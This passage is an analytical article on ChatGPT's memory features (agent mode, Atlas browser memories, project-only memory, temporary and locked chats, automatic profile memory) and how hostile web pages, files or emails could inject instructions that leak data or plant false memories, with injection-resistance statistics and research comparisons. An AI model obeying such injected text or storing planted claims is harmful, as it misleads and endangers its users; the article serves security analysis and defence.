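OpenAI's stated reason was that a hostile page could have told the agent to send the user's memories to an attacker. OpenAI did not mention that a page could also add a false memory, even though Rehberger had been demonstrating this since May 2024. The outside security firms that tested the agent before launch also focused on attacks that could steal data.

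Turning memory off should have prevented both leaks and false memories, but OpenAI's reason for doing so still matters for what it might do later. Once it had another way to stop leaks, such as the public-index rule of January 2026, it would have had much less reason to keep memory off, even though the risk of false memories would not have changed.

The decision was a sensible precaution against leaks. An attacker could still steal email and files that the agent reached through connected apps, but users chose those apps themselves, and OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* advised them to enable only the ones a task needed. Memory would have been available during every task, including details from months of unrelated chats that the agent would rarely need, such as a user's divorce when it was looking for a restaurant.

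Chats with the agent stayed in the user's conversation history until the user deleted them. If chat-history reference drew on these chats, text from a hostile page could have influenced ChatGPT's memory after the task ended. OpenAI does not explain in the system card whether disabling memory also prevented this.

### How often the model resisted injected instructions

OpenAI published results from four tests of how often the model ignored hostile or irrelevant instructions. For three of them, it also gave results for two versions of Operator, one built on GPT-4o and the other on o3.

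| Test | ChatGPT agent | Operator (GPT-4o) | Operator (o3) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Irrelevant instructions or attempts to steal data, on synthetic pages in a text browser | 99.5% | – | – |
| Irrelevant instructions, in the visual browser | 95% | 82% | 89% |
| Theft of data already in the conversation, in the visual browser | 78% | 75% | 80% |
| Theft of data the agent must first fetch, in the visual browser | 67% | 58% | 75% |

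OpenAI's help page for the agent gives an example of the attack in the last row. A user asks the agent to find a restaurant, and a website has a malicious comment containing instructions to look up a password reset code in Gmail and send it to the attacker.

A leak from memory would have been closer to the third row, because saved memories would have been in the context from the start of the task. The model failed 22% of the cases in that row, which is a strong argument for keeping memory out of the agent's context, regardless of what OpenAI thought about false memories.

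The new agent scored lower than the o3 version of Operator on both data-theft tests. OpenAI doesn't give the number of cases, so it is hard to tell whether the difference is real. With 100 cases per test, for instance, an eight-point gap could easily arise by chance. Still, the results give no sign that the new agent protected data better, even though it was better at ignoring irrelevant instructions.

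The percentages are for the model alone. A real attack also had to get past OpenAI's automated monitors, the agent's requests for confirmation and a "watch mode" that paused work on sensitive sites when the user stopped watching. So the 67% score does not mean a third of such attacks would have succeeded against the finished product.

The tests were easier than real life in another respect, because they used a set of prepared cases and a real attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 39%. Willison made a similar point about Atlas's defences, writing that "in application security 99% is a failing grade".

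None of the tests measured memory poisoning, as expected for a product without memory. The system card shows that OpenAI was already using confirmation steps for other risky actions. The agent asked for confirmation in 91% of the cases where it should have, and in 100% of financial transactions. OpenAI thinks the 91% figure understates the true rate because of flaws in the test. However, OpenAI had trained the model to ask, while Rehberger proposed a confirmation step for memory writes that would run in the software.

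The disagreement about training came up again when Atlas launched. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, described new training that rewarded the model for ignoring malicious instructions, along with overlapping guardrails and systems to detect attacks. He also called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem". The security blog mbgsec replied in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) that such training was "mostly wasted effort" and that engineering could already achieve a lot.

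That seems too harsh on training, given that the agent resisted 95% of irrelevant instructions in the visual browser, compared with 82% for the GPT-4o version of Operator. But the data-theft results support the case for engineering. Turning memory off was an engineering measure, since the software then gives the model no memories to leak.

### Whether the agent got its memory back

When OpenAI launched Atlas, three months after ChatGPT agent, it still kept the agent away from memory. The browser included an agent mode, in which ChatGPT could click through websites for the user. Willison's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* quotes OpenAI's help page from launch day, which said that agent mode could not "read or write ChatGPT memories". This restriction covers both leaks of stored memories and memory poisoning.

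A later version of the help text, OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*, omits both the restriction and the earlier statement that the agent could not use saved passwords or autofill data. It still lists other limits, such as a ban on downloading files.

OpenAI may have lifted the restriction, or it may only have shortened the list. The omission is weak evidence of a change, because the launch announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (OpenAI, 2025), had the same shorter list on the same day that the help page still ruled out memory. OpenAI's help pages are also not always consistent. The page for ChatGPT agent begins with a notice that the agent is no longer available, then explains how to start it.

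The agent's release notes, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* (2025), list its launch in July 2025 and its extension to Enterprise and Edu plans in August. None of these documents establishes that memory ever became available in agent mode, or gives a date for it. By late 2026 OpenAI had withdrawn the agent and was directing users to a successor, ChatGPT Work.

### How a visited page became a browser memory

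OpenAI released Atlas for macOS on 21 October 2025. In ordinary chats in the browser, ChatGPT could draw on the user's existing memory. Atlas also offered browser memories, which users had to turn on. With them, a user could ask ChatGPT to find all the job postings they had looked at the week before and summarise trends in the industry.

According to the help page on data controls, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas*, a browser memory came about in five steps:

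1. The user opened a page, and OpenAI's servers summarised its content. Users of macOS 26 could choose to have their own computer do this instead.
2. Filters removed sensitive data. On certain sites, such as adult sites, OpenAI blocked summaries altogether.
3. OpenAI deleted the page content right after summarising it.
4. The software used the filtered summary to update the browser memories.
5. OpenAI deleted the summary within seven days and kept the browser memory.

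The memories this process produced were short descriptions of the user's interests and habits. OpenAI's examples include a user researching a trip to Big Sur and another who regularly browses two websites about tea.

Most of the earlier attacks needed the victim to ask for a summary, upload a file or click a prepared link. With browser memories turned on, the woman from the earlier examples would only have had to open the page about tomatoes in Atlas. If the summary of the page repeated the hidden claim that she was 71, the claim could have entered her browser memories. She could have found it in a list in the settings, but the help page does not mention a notice like "Memory updated".

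Deleting the page content and the summary protected privacy but made attacks harder to investigate. If the woman had noticed the false age two months later, OpenAI would no longer have had the text that caused it.

Deleting browsing history also deleted the memories associated with it, so the software apparently kept some record of where each memory came from. OpenAI could perhaps have used this link to remove every memory that came from a page it later identified as malicious, but it presented the link only as a way for users to control their data.

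### Filters for private data

OpenAI says the filters are designed to keep out private data. The examples on its help page are all private information: government IDs, bank account numbers, login details, addresses, medical records and financial information. A hostile instruction doesn't fit any of these categories. OpenAI also refers to "safety" filters without defining them, and these may have included a check for injections.

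If the filters worked as described, they would have stopped some poisoning by accident, such as a page's attempt to plant a false diagnosis or a fraudster's account number. They would probably have missed a false age or a false claim that the user trusted a particular shop.

Businesses had an obvious reason to try this. Another of OpenAI's examples is a memory that the user finds dinner recipes on EatingWell, a food website. A gardening shop would benefit from a similar memory about itself, and a planted one would look the same as a true one. The companies in Microsoft's report needed people to click a button before an assistant would save a memory about them. In Atlas, a company could have put the same sentence on its own page, so that a visit was enough.

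The filters also missed some of the private data they were supposed to catch. In a test, Lena Cohen, a technologist at the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, found that Atlas had saved information about sexual and reproductive health services and the name of a real doctor. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT Atlas is a privacy minefield* reported the test, citing The Washington Post. This was one person's test, so it doesn't show how often the filters miss such data.

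It is harder to estimate how often a hostile page would have succeeded. A hidden line had to survive the summary and then the update to the browser memories, and either step could have dropped it as irrelevant. In the MemoryDojo tests, a similar extraction step in Mem0 kept out some of the poison but let most of it through. Atlas may have done better or worse. LayerX's Tainted Memories attack does not help with the estimate because it changed ChatGPT's own memory rather than the browser memories.

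### How separate the two memories were

OpenAI described browser memories and ChatGPT memories as separate. Turning one off did not turn off the other, and deleting all chats left browser memories in place.

Information could still pass between saved memories and browser memories. According to the help page, Atlas took the user's saved memories and custom instructions into account when it created browser memories, so a poisoned saved memory could have affected what Atlas recorded about later pages. ChatGPT also used browser memories in the user's chats. If a false browser memory influenced a conversation, ChatGPT might have saved a memory based on that conversation, leaving the error in both places. OpenAI doesn't say whether it guarded against this.

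Agent mode could also use browser memories if the user had turned them on. This is hard to reconcile with the reason OpenAI gave in July for turning memory off. A list of the trips, recipes and shops someone has viewed is less sensitive than years of chats, but a hostile page could try to extract it in the same way.

At launch, pages the agent visited did not enter the user's browsing history, so they probably did not produce browser memories. If so, a page could have planted a false memory when the user opened it, but not when the agent visited it during a task. The agent might later have relied on that false memory when buying something.

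### The end of Atlas

In July 2026 OpenAI announced that Atlas would stop working on 9 August, less than ten months after its launch. OpenAI's notice to users, *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, said the company was moving the browser's agent functions into ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, and building on what it had learned from Atlas. *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI was merging the three products into one desktop app, and described the closure as part of an effort to cut side projects and catch up with Anthropic.

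In its notice, OpenAI doesn't link the shutdown to any attack. It mentions security only as a reason for users to switch to another browser, since an abandoned one may stop receiving updates. The shutdown ended the collection of new browser memories in Atlas, so attackers could no longer poison them there. It would not have fixed Tainted Memories, because that flaw was in ChatGPT's website.

The notice told users what would happen to their bookmarks, tabs, history, cookies and conversations, but did not mention browser memories. OpenAI addressed those after the shutdown in another help page, *ChatGPT Atlas retirement*. Deleting ChatGPT chats does not delete browser memories, and uninstalling Atlas or changing ChatGPT's memory settings may not delete them either. OpenAI directs people with questions or requests about Atlas data to its Privacy Portal or support team.

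While Atlas worked, users could delete browser memories by deleting the browsing history behind them, but OpenAI had warned that the browser might no longer open after 9 August, so former users may have lost that option. On the retirement page, OpenAI does not explain whether ChatGPT still uses leftover browser memories or when the company will delete them. If ChatGPT no longer uses them, a poisoned memory can't affect any answers, and the remaining concern is privacy. If it does, the false age that Atlas recorded could still affect answers after the browser stops working.

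### Memory in the products that followed

OpenAI Academy's *ChatGPT Work Champion Launch Resources* describes ChatGPT Work as an agent for "substantial, multi-step work that outgrows a conversation". It can use a cloud browser, which runs on a remote computer and can continue a task after the user has closed their own. The new desktop app also has a built-in browser, where the user and ChatGPT see the same page.

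Each browser keeps its own cookies and signed-in sessions, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* and *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. Neither help page mentions ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI's general page on memory does not name ChatGPT Work or the pages it visits as possible sources for memory.

Web text might still reach memory through past chats, which the general page lists. Users start a Work task in ChatGPT and follow its progress in a conversation. If the memory system treats that conversation like any other chat, it could pick up a false statement from a web page. The help pages for the two browsers and for memory do not make clear whether it treats the conversation this way, or whether ChatGPT can consult memory while it works in either browser.

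OpenAI is clearer about ordinary web searches. As of autumn 2026, it says ChatGPT may use remembered details to write a better query, such as a user's dietary preferences when they search for a restaurant. This is useful, and most users would probably expect it. It also means that memory now routinely shapes what ChatGPT looks up, whereas in July 2025 OpenAI kept memory out of its browsing agent entirely.

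The new browsers can do more than agent mode in Atlas could. The built-in browser supports downloads, extensions, autofill and password management, so an attacker whose injection succeeds might have more tools to misuse. OpenAI has also added protections. By default, ChatGPT asks before visiting a new website, and in the cloud browser it also asks before actions such as payments. When users sign in through the cloud browser's secure form, the model can't see their username or password.

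These permissions apply to websites and actions, not to which of a site's statements ChatGPT may remember. A user who lets ChatGPT open a well-known gardening site also lets it read the comments there, and Tenable's attack showed that a comment can be enough to alter its memory.

OpenAI announced dots, its always-on personal agents, on 29 September 2026. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reported that they run on GPT-6 Astra and that each has its own cloud computer. The results for ChatGPT agent are therefore weak evidence about dots. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a section on prompt injection.

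OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes protections that include a separate check before a dot acts. That check would help against memory poisoning only if it also ran before the dot stored something for later. OpenAI could turn memory off in ChatGPT agent because each task was largely self-contained. An agent with ongoing responsibilities has to remember information from day to day, so turning memory off would defeat much of its purpose.

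## Project-only memory and temporary chats

ChatGPT users can restrict memory without turning it off. Project-only memory keeps what ChatGPT learns in one project separate from everything else. A temporary chat creates no memories unless the user saves it, and it can ignore existing ones. Both settings limit where a poisoned memory can be written or read, although OpenAI presented them as tools for privacy and focus and did not mention attacks.

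### A separate memory for each project

A project in ChatGPT is a folder of related chats and files with its own instructions. On 22 August 2025, OpenAI began letting users choose project-only memory when creating a project. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), ChatGPT would use other chats in the project as context, ignore the user's saved memories, and carry nothing from the project into chats outside it. The setting was first available on the website and in the Windows app. On 3 September, OpenAI extended projects to the Free plan.

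OpenAI recommended project-only memory for long-running or sensitive work. A guide from the same year suggested it for client work, to avoid "context spillover". *Using projects in ChatGPT* (2026) recommends it for keeping "clear boundaries between projects". Willison, who had asked for memory within projects in May 2025, wrote that the setting was what he had most wanted from ChatGPT's memory, because he wanted to control which old conversations ChatGPT considered.

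The setting still helps against poisoning. Suppose the woman whose age ChatGPT has wrongly saved as 71 starts a project for her running, with project-only memory. ChatGPT can't consult the false age there, so it has to rely on what she says in the project. If a hostile page later poisons one of the project's chats, ChatGPT can't draw on that chat when she asks it something outside the project. If the setting works as OpenAI describes, this protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

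At first, users could choose project-only memory only when they created a project. Since 14 August 2026, users on every plan have been able to change the setting on existing unshared projects. OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT* warns that a change may take a few hours to take effect, so someone who opens a suspicious file right after switching to project-only memory may not yet be protected.

Switching a project to project-only memory also removes that project's information from the memory ChatGPT uses elsewhere. This could help a user who discovers that a chat in an ordinary project was poisoned weeks earlier. OpenAI doesn't specify whether this also deletes saved memories created in that chat, so the user would still need to check for them.

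Users cannot set all their projects to project-only memory at once. The setting also requires memory to be on for the account, so a user who turned memory off as a precaution would have to turn it back on, making it available in chats outside the project too.

Projects with default memory offer much less protection. On personal and Business plans, chats inside and outside such a project can draw on each other, except for chats in project-only projects. On Enterprise and Edu plans, ChatGPT keeps conversations within each project even by default, but it still uses saved memories there, so an employee's poisoned saved memory could affect answers in a project that is closed to outside chats.

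### What can go wrong inside a project

Project-only memory does not protect a project from hostile text that is already in it. ChatGPT can use a project's files in any of the project's chats, so a hostile file can work much like a planted memory even if ChatGPT never saves one. If the woman adds a running guide that falsely gives her age as 71, ChatGPT could repeat the error in the project she created to avoid it. OpenAI also provides no list of what ChatGPT remembers within a project. To stop ChatGPT from using a particular conversation, the user has to delete it or, where the settings allow, move it out of the project.

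Besides uploading files, users can add Google Drive folders and Slack channels to a private project as sources, which OpenAI recommends for keeping the context up to date. But after a user has checked these sources, anyone who can post in the channel or edit the files can still change what ChatGPT reads.

Users can also save one of ChatGPT's answers as a project source. If the answer repeats a false statement from a hostile page, that statement becomes reference material for later chats. It may look more trustworthy than it did on the original page because it is in ChatGPT's own words. Tenable's attack through SearchGPT had a similar advantage.

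Connected apps still work in project chats, so a malicious email could reach ChatGPT there too. OpenAI says ChatGPT "may ask you to confirm" before an app searches outside the project, but doesn't promise that it always will. ChatGPT Work is not available in projects with project-only memory. OpenAI gives no reason, but the restriction removes one way web text could enter the project.

### Shared projects

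Shared projects always use project-only memory, and the owner can't switch one to default memory, even after removing everyone else. ChatGPT also can't use a member's own memories, custom instructions or outside chats in the project. This protects privacy by preventing ChatGPT from repeating one member's memories to another. It also prevents a memory that an attacker planted in one member's account from affecting answers for the whole group.

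Members can still affect each other through the project, because ChatGPT can draw on all the project's chats, files and instructions. A member with edit access can upload files and change the project's instructions. ChatGPT is supposed to follow those instructions, so a malicious member doesn't need a prompt injection. Even a member with only chat access can add chats that ChatGPT may use as context. An honest member could cause the same harm by uploading a client's document without knowing that it contains hidden instructions.

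On personal plans, a project's owner can share it with anyone who has a link. A stranger who gets the link can then join with any ChatGPT account until the project reaches its limit of 5 collaborators on the Free plan, 10 on Go and Plus, and 100 on Pro. Owners can reduce the risk by inviting people by name and giving them only chat access unless they need to edit.

Members of a shared project can see who started each chat, which should help them trace a bad one. Deleting a hostile file removes it for everyone, though someone can add it again. A member who leaves can copy their own chats into a new project, but OpenAI does not say which memory setting the copy gets. If it is default memory, a poisoned chat that had been confined to the shared project could begin to influence that person's other chats.

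### How temporary chats changed

In 2024, temporary chats neither used nor created memories. This made them a good place to open a suspicious document, because an old poisoned memory could not affect the chat and the document could not add a new one. Temporary chats still followed the user's custom instructions, although OpenAI described them as starting with "a blank slate".

On 27 August 2026, OpenAI began offering two kinds of temporary chat. A personalised one can use existing memories, custom instructions and plugins, which can include connected apps. An unpersonalised one uses none of these, so it is slightly stricter than the original temporary chat. The user chooses between them before sending the first message and can't switch later in that chat. Neither kind creates or updates memories while it remains temporary.

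At launch, temporary chats were not personalised unless the user chose otherwise. Notebookcheck's *Temporary chat can now use your saved memories* (2026) confirmed this on 29 August and found the new menu on a free account in Germany, although OpenAI had announced it only for paid plans.

OpenAI later reversed the default. By late October, it stated that "Personalization is on by default for temporary chats" and that ChatGPT remembers the user's choice. This statement appears in a passage about Enterprise and Edu plans, but in *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, from the same month, OpenAI also tells users in general that they can turn personalisation off. OpenAI had not announced the reversal in its release notes by the end of November.

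The new default matters more for memory poisoning than the new option did. Someone who learned in 2024 that temporary chats ignore memory might now open one to discuss something private without checking the menu, and a planted memory could affect the answers. Because plugins are also available, a memory like the one in ZombieAgent could lead ChatGPT to open an attacker's email.

OpenAI says ChatGPT may use limited context from earlier conversations for safety in rare, high-risk situations, even in an unpersonalised chat. OpenAI may also keep a copy of a temporary chat for up to 30 days. The copy is a privacy concern, but it should not become a memory unless the user saves the chat.

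### Saving a temporary chat

Since August 2026, users have also been able to save a temporary chat, which turns it into a regular chat even if it began without personalisation. If memory is on, ChatGPT can then use the conversation to personalise later answers. A document in the chat that could not plant a memory before the chat was saved may therefore influence those answers.

When a user saves the chat, ChatGPT may also save eligible uploaded files to Library or Space, where it stores files. OpenAI says memory can draw on files in Library, depending on the user's plan and region. The false statement could then reach memory through both the conversation and the uploaded document.

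The user could also continue the conversation after saving it. ChatGPT would then be able to write memories, and the document's hidden instruction would probably still be in the context. The instruction could take effect in a later turn, like Rehberger's delayed memory requests in 2024.

OpenAI does not describe any check for hostile content when a user saves a chat. People are most likely to save a chat because the answer was useful, and a poisoned answer can look useful. Copying the answer into a notes app would preserve it without letting ChatGPT draw on the conversation later.

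### Four ways to open the same document

Suppose ChatGPT's memories of the woman still include the false age when a stranger sends her a running guide. The guide contains a hidden instruction for ChatGPT to remember that she trusts a particular supplement shop. She uploads the guide and asks ChatGPT for a training plan based on it.

| Where she opens the guide | Can the false age affect her plan? | Can the guide plant a new memory? |
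|---|---|---|
| Regular chat with memory on | Yes | Yes |
| Personalised temporary chat | Yes | No, unless she saves the chat |
| Unpersonalised temporary chat | No | No, unless she saves the chat |
| New project with project-only memory | No | Not outside the project, but later chats inside it can draw on the guide |

"Yes" means that the settings allow it. ChatGPT might still ignore the hidden instruction, or write the plan without using her age.

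In a regular chat, the two problems can combine. ChatGPT could write a plan for a 71-year-old and save the shop as one she trusts, then recommend the shop whenever she asks about nutrition. A personalised temporary chat would stop ChatGPT from saving the shop, but the plan would still be wrong. She could easily trust the plan anyway, because the word "temporary" suggests a fresh start.

An unpersonalised chat is the best choice if she only needs to read the guide once. The guide can still influence the answer, such as by making ChatGPT recommend the shop in the plan. It could also contain instructions to leak whatever she types or uploads there. OpenAI does not list web access among the features an unpersonalised chat turns off, so she would still depend on OpenAI's link checks.

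A new project is better if she wants to return to the guide. She could keep it apart from her other work and delete the whole project if she became suspicious. Adding the guide to her existing running project would be worse, because the hostile text could affect every later chat there. A project with default memory would give her little more protection than a regular chat.

She could also use a second account. Since 30 October 2026, the iOS and Android apps have let people stay signed in to two accounts, and OpenAI says each keeps its own chats and memory. A second account used only for untrusted documents would keep the false age out and confine any new memory to that account. But she would have to remember to switch, and poisoned documents opened there could still affect one another.

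### Locked chats

OpenAI introduced locked chats on 20 October 2026. They hide a conversation from the regular history and search until the user enters a PIN or uses the device's authentication. They are unrelated to Lockdown Mode.

OpenAI says locked chats can use relevant information from regular memory, so an old poisoned memory can still affect them. It also says messages sent after the user locks a chat do not personalise regular chats. If the woman opened the running guide in a locked chat, ChatGPT could still use her false age, but the guide should not cause it to recommend the supplement shop in her regular chats.

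ChatGPT might use new messages in one locked chat to personalise other locked chats. Android Authority's *ChatGPT could soon let you lock chats behind a PIN or fingerprint* (2026) found text describing this in an unreleased version of the app. OpenAI's help page doesn't mention it, so the released feature may work differently.

Locking a chat after ChatGPT has read a hostile document does not erase what ChatGPT remembered before the lock. If the user permanently unlocks the chat, ChatGPT may use the full conversation for regular memory, including messages the lock had kept separate. In workplaces, locked chats remain in the message logs available to the organisation for compliance, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026). These logs could help investigators find the document that planted a memory.

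## Chat-history reference and automatic memory

In April 2025, OpenAI introduced chat-history reference, which lets ChatGPT also use information that never appears in the list of saved memories. A user who suspects poisoning can therefore no longer rely on checking that list. In June 2026, OpenAI added a stronger background process that keeps rewriting a profile of the user. OpenAI presented both changes as product improvements and did not connect either with attacks, but they changed how hostile text can reach memory and what happens to it there.

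### What ChatGPT received about its users in 2025

OpenAI wrote in its notes on the April 2025 update that memory worked through both saved memories and "insights ChatGPT gathers from past chats". ChatGPT had no page where users could read these insights. People who had already opted out of memory stayed opted out.

Willison first guessed that ChatGPT searched old conversations for relevant passages. Rehberger expected the same, so he asked ChatGPT three times about very specific conversations from about a year earlier. It didn't know they had taken place. He then had o3, an OpenAI model, print its system prompt, and checked the results on two accounts. Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You* (2025) lists five sections that came after the saved memories:

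| Section | Contents | Amount he found |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant response preferences | Assumptions about how the user likes answers | 15 entries |
| Notable past conversation topics | Summaries of themes over months or years | 8 entries; none in a second account |
| Helpful user insights | Facts such as name, city and profession | 14 entries |
| Recent conversation content | Time, a summary of a few words, and everything the user typed | About 40 chats |
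| User interaction metadata | Subscription plan, country, screen size, average message length and similar data | 17 entries on the web, 12 in the macOS app |

This is Rehberger's reconstruction as of early May 2025, based on what the model printed about itself. He found invented details in that output, which sometimes repeated items from the lower sections in the list of saved memories and once listed three "memory-wipe events" that had never happened. He still thought his reconstruction was close to the truth, because the two accounts gave similar results. OpenAI later said that the 2025 version curated memories in the background from chat history, which supports the main point.

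ChatGPT therefore started each new chat with a prewritten description of the user. Willison had to repeat an experiment because ChatGPT already had his location, Half Moon Bay, from earlier chats. He objected that a complex set of conditions could now invisibly affect the model's output. A user with a poisoned memory might therefore get a strange answer because of text they could not inspect.

The section on recent chats contained the user's messages but none of ChatGPT's replies. Rehberger suspected OpenAI left them out partly because including them would have made prompt injection a significant risk. If the woman from the earlier examples asked for a summary of the tomato article, her request would appear in later chats, but the hidden line about her age would not. Only the few words summarising the chat could include anything from the page. Rehberger found that an indirect prompt injection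 could influence those words, but called the effect "very limited" and left the explanation for a later post.

If his reconstruction is right, ChatGPT could still have treated some hostile text as the user's own, such as code that a victim pasted into the chat, as in Schwartzman's attack, or a prompt that a link submitted automatically. Either could have reached the next 40 or so chats without ChatGPT saving a memory, and later ones if the background process turned it into an "insight". This is an inference from the layout he described, and he did not report testing it.

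In the same post, Embrace The Red noted that an injection could still save an ordinary memory without the user's consent, as in the older attack. Chat-history reference also gave attackers more data to steal, as Rehberger demonstrated with a malicious PDF.

### From a list to a profile

On 4 June 2026 OpenAI began giving Plus and Pro users in the United States Dreaming V3, a new version of dreaming. Users in other countries and on the Free and Go plans were to get it in the following weeks. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* reported that free accounts would get memories from dreaming for the first time. OpenAI attributed this to a roughly fivefold cut in the computing power needed to serve those users.

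The 2025 version had only supplemented saved memories, and OpenAI says it was never good enough to work alone. The new version can work alone. It draws on many conversations and updates what it has written as time passes, so "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, the result is a prose profile with categories such as work, hobbies and travel, rather than a list of separate facts. Users see part of this profile in the memory summary.

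*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Zannettou, 2026) examined 2,050 memories from 80 ChatGPT users and found that the system had created 96% of them without the user asking. This can be consistent with OpenAI's complaint that saved memories relied on strong cues, since ChatGPT may have missed most of the details worth saving while users asked it to save even fewer. If so, automatic memory extends something ChatGPT was already doing.

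In the same study, 84% of the memories came directly from what the user had told ChatGPT, a good result for fidelity. The rest had a looser basis, and 52% of all the memories contained psychological insights about the user. A user who finds an odd statement in their profile could reasonably take it for a bad guess by ChatGPT and not suspect an attack.

### What OpenAI's tests measured

OpenAI compared its 2024 saved memories, 2025 combined system and new 2026 system on three tests. It published the scores below, but gave no 2024 score for staying current.

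| Test | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Recalling facts about the user | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 31.4% | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying current | – | 52.2% | 75.1% |

The first test uses a request that ChatGPT can answer well only by recalling a fact from earlier chats. In OpenAI's example, a photographer asks what to buy for "my underwater photography setup" without naming the camera. The second checks whether ChatGPT applies a learned preference, such as suggesting meals without meat to a vegetarian. The third uses questions whose right answer depends on how much time has passed, such as a request for takeaway after the user returns home from Singapore.

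Failures to recall a fact fell by almost half, from 32.1% in 2025 to 17.2% in 2026. The new system still got about a quarter of the time-dependent questions wrong.

None of the three tests, as OpenAI describes them, measures resistance to planted content. They measure how well ChatGPT uses what it remembers, on the assumption that the remembered information is true. If the woman's profile falsely gave her age as 71, an exercise plan for a 71-year-old would count as a success on the first test. Better recall helps an attacker as much as it helps the user, unless something keeps the false statement out of the profile.

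OpenAI could add a test of resistance to memory poisoning without much difficulty. It could place a false claim about the user in a web page or file, let the background process run, and measure how often the claim appeared in later answers, using the same conversations without the false claim for comparison. OpenAI may have done this internally, but it published no such result with the launch.

### A write with no moment to interrupt

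ChatGPT creates a saved memory through a tool call, and the software could ask the user for approval at that point. Automatic memory can be written after the conversation, in a process the user doesn't see. OpenAI's help page on memory doesn't describe a notice like "Memory updated" for changes to the profile.

To provide the protection of Rehberger's confirmation step here, OpenAI would have to give the background process a record of where each passage came from, so that the process could ignore a stranger's text or ask the user about it later. Pulipaka and colleagues also point out that by the time a separate memory process of this kind runs, the system has already taken in the hostile content.

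Having a second process save memories could also help, because an instruction that gets ChatGPT to call a tool may have no effect on a process that doesn't check for instructions. Using a simulated assistant, Pulipaka and colleagues compared a design in which the model saved memories with its own tool to one in which the model only answered the user and a separate memory manager processed the conversation and selected what to keep. The table gives the share of attacks that planted the intended memory.

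| Model and type of planted memory | Model's own tool | Separate manager |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4, preferences and beliefs | 99.4% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.4, actions and tool use | 97.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5, preferences and beliefs | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.5, actions and tool use | 91.5% | 46.5% |

The separate manager was clearly harder to poison, especially with memories meant to change what an agent does, but three in four planted preferences still got through on GPT-5.5. The main tests of defences, such as stricter system prompts, covered only the design in which the model writes its own memories, so the results may not apply to a background process.

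This is the closest published comparison to the change OpenAI made, but it did not test ChatGPT's new memory. The simulated manager evaluated one interaction at a time, while dreaming combines many. The paper's tests on the live ChatGPT website predate the new system. There seems to be no public test of poisoning Dreaming V3 as of early December 2026, so the weaknesses discussed below are inferred from its design and from experiments on other systems.

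### Files and emails as sources

Rehberger's reconstruction suggests that in 2025 most of what ChatGPT carried over from recent chats was text the user had typed. As of October 2026, OpenAI lists a wider range of sources, which vary by plan and region: past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files in Library, and content from connected apps such as Gmail. The files and app content are often written by other people.

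OpenAI doesn't explain what memory does with a file or an email. The background process might read it and write its contents into the profile, or ChatGPT might look it up only when a question seems to call for it. OpenAI's post on dreaming mentions only conversations as source material for the process, which favours the second reading. However, the help page tells users who want to remove a piece of information to delete it from the memory summary and also from files and connected apps. That suggests the same information can end up in both places.

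A stranger could email a ChatGPT user a "membership renewal" that wrongly gives her age as 71. Deleting the email should fix the problem if ChatGPT only looks the email up, but the error can remain if the background process has merged the age into her profile. OpenAI's rule that some app content can block new memory writes might prevent the merge, but the company hasn't said whether the rule applies to the background process.

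Merging also makes the damage harder to recognise. A saved memory would read "the user is 71", while a profile might omit the number and describe the woman as an older runner who is returning to exercise and prefers gentle routines. The false age then affects three statements, none of which looks planted. Correcting her age would not necessarily correct the other two.

Yang and colleagues allowed for this in their MemoryDojo tests by counting an entry as poisoned if it repeated the planted text word for word, paraphrased it, or kept only a fragment. They also distinguished persistence, where the original entry survives, from propagation, where the poison spreads into new entries or previously harmless older ones. An agent can cause propagation by acting on a poisoned memory and then storing an account of what it did.

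The same could happen in ChatGPT. The woman asks for an exercise plan, and ChatGPT writes one for a 71-year-old. That chat joins her history, so the next time the process runs, it may find the age in two places. To avoid a simpler version of this loop, Yang and colleagues left recalled memories out of what each system stored after a session. OpenAI's 2025 design may also have limited the loop, because it kept ChatGPT's replies out of the section on recent chats. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the 2026 system reads ChatGPT's replies.

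### Whether revision removes a planted item

Revision could also work in the user's favour, because ChatGPT may drop a planted statement when it rewrites its profile of the user. According to OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, details from past chats can change as ChatGPT updates what is helpful to remember, but saved memories stay until the user deletes them. A planted saved memory can therefore remain unchanged for years.

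The outcome depends on the rules for revising memories, and OpenAI hasn't published its rules. *Can an LLM dream?* (2026) describes a research system in which a model rewrites an assistant's memory every night. Its instructions are to keep what came up more than once and what was surprising or new, prefer the newer version when something has changed, and let one-off details fade.

These rules conflict when applied to the false age. It appeared once, on the tomato page, so it should fade, but it is also surprising, which is a reason to keep it. If the profile already gives the woman's age as 34, the process could treat 71 as an update and replace the correct age. The research system's instructions also require the model to fill the available space with specifics from the day's conversations, so a stray detail is more likely to get in while the memory is still growing.

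A process that compares many chats has an advantage over a list of separate notes because it can check details against each other. The woman may have mentioned her tenth university reunion, her job and her toddler. A model instructed to look for contradictions could find that these details make it unlikely that she is 71. They would not conflict with a claim that she trusts a particular supplement shop. Revision is therefore more likely to remove false facts that the user's own chats contradict than false preferences that fit with everything else. The companies in Microsoft's report were trying to plant such preferences.

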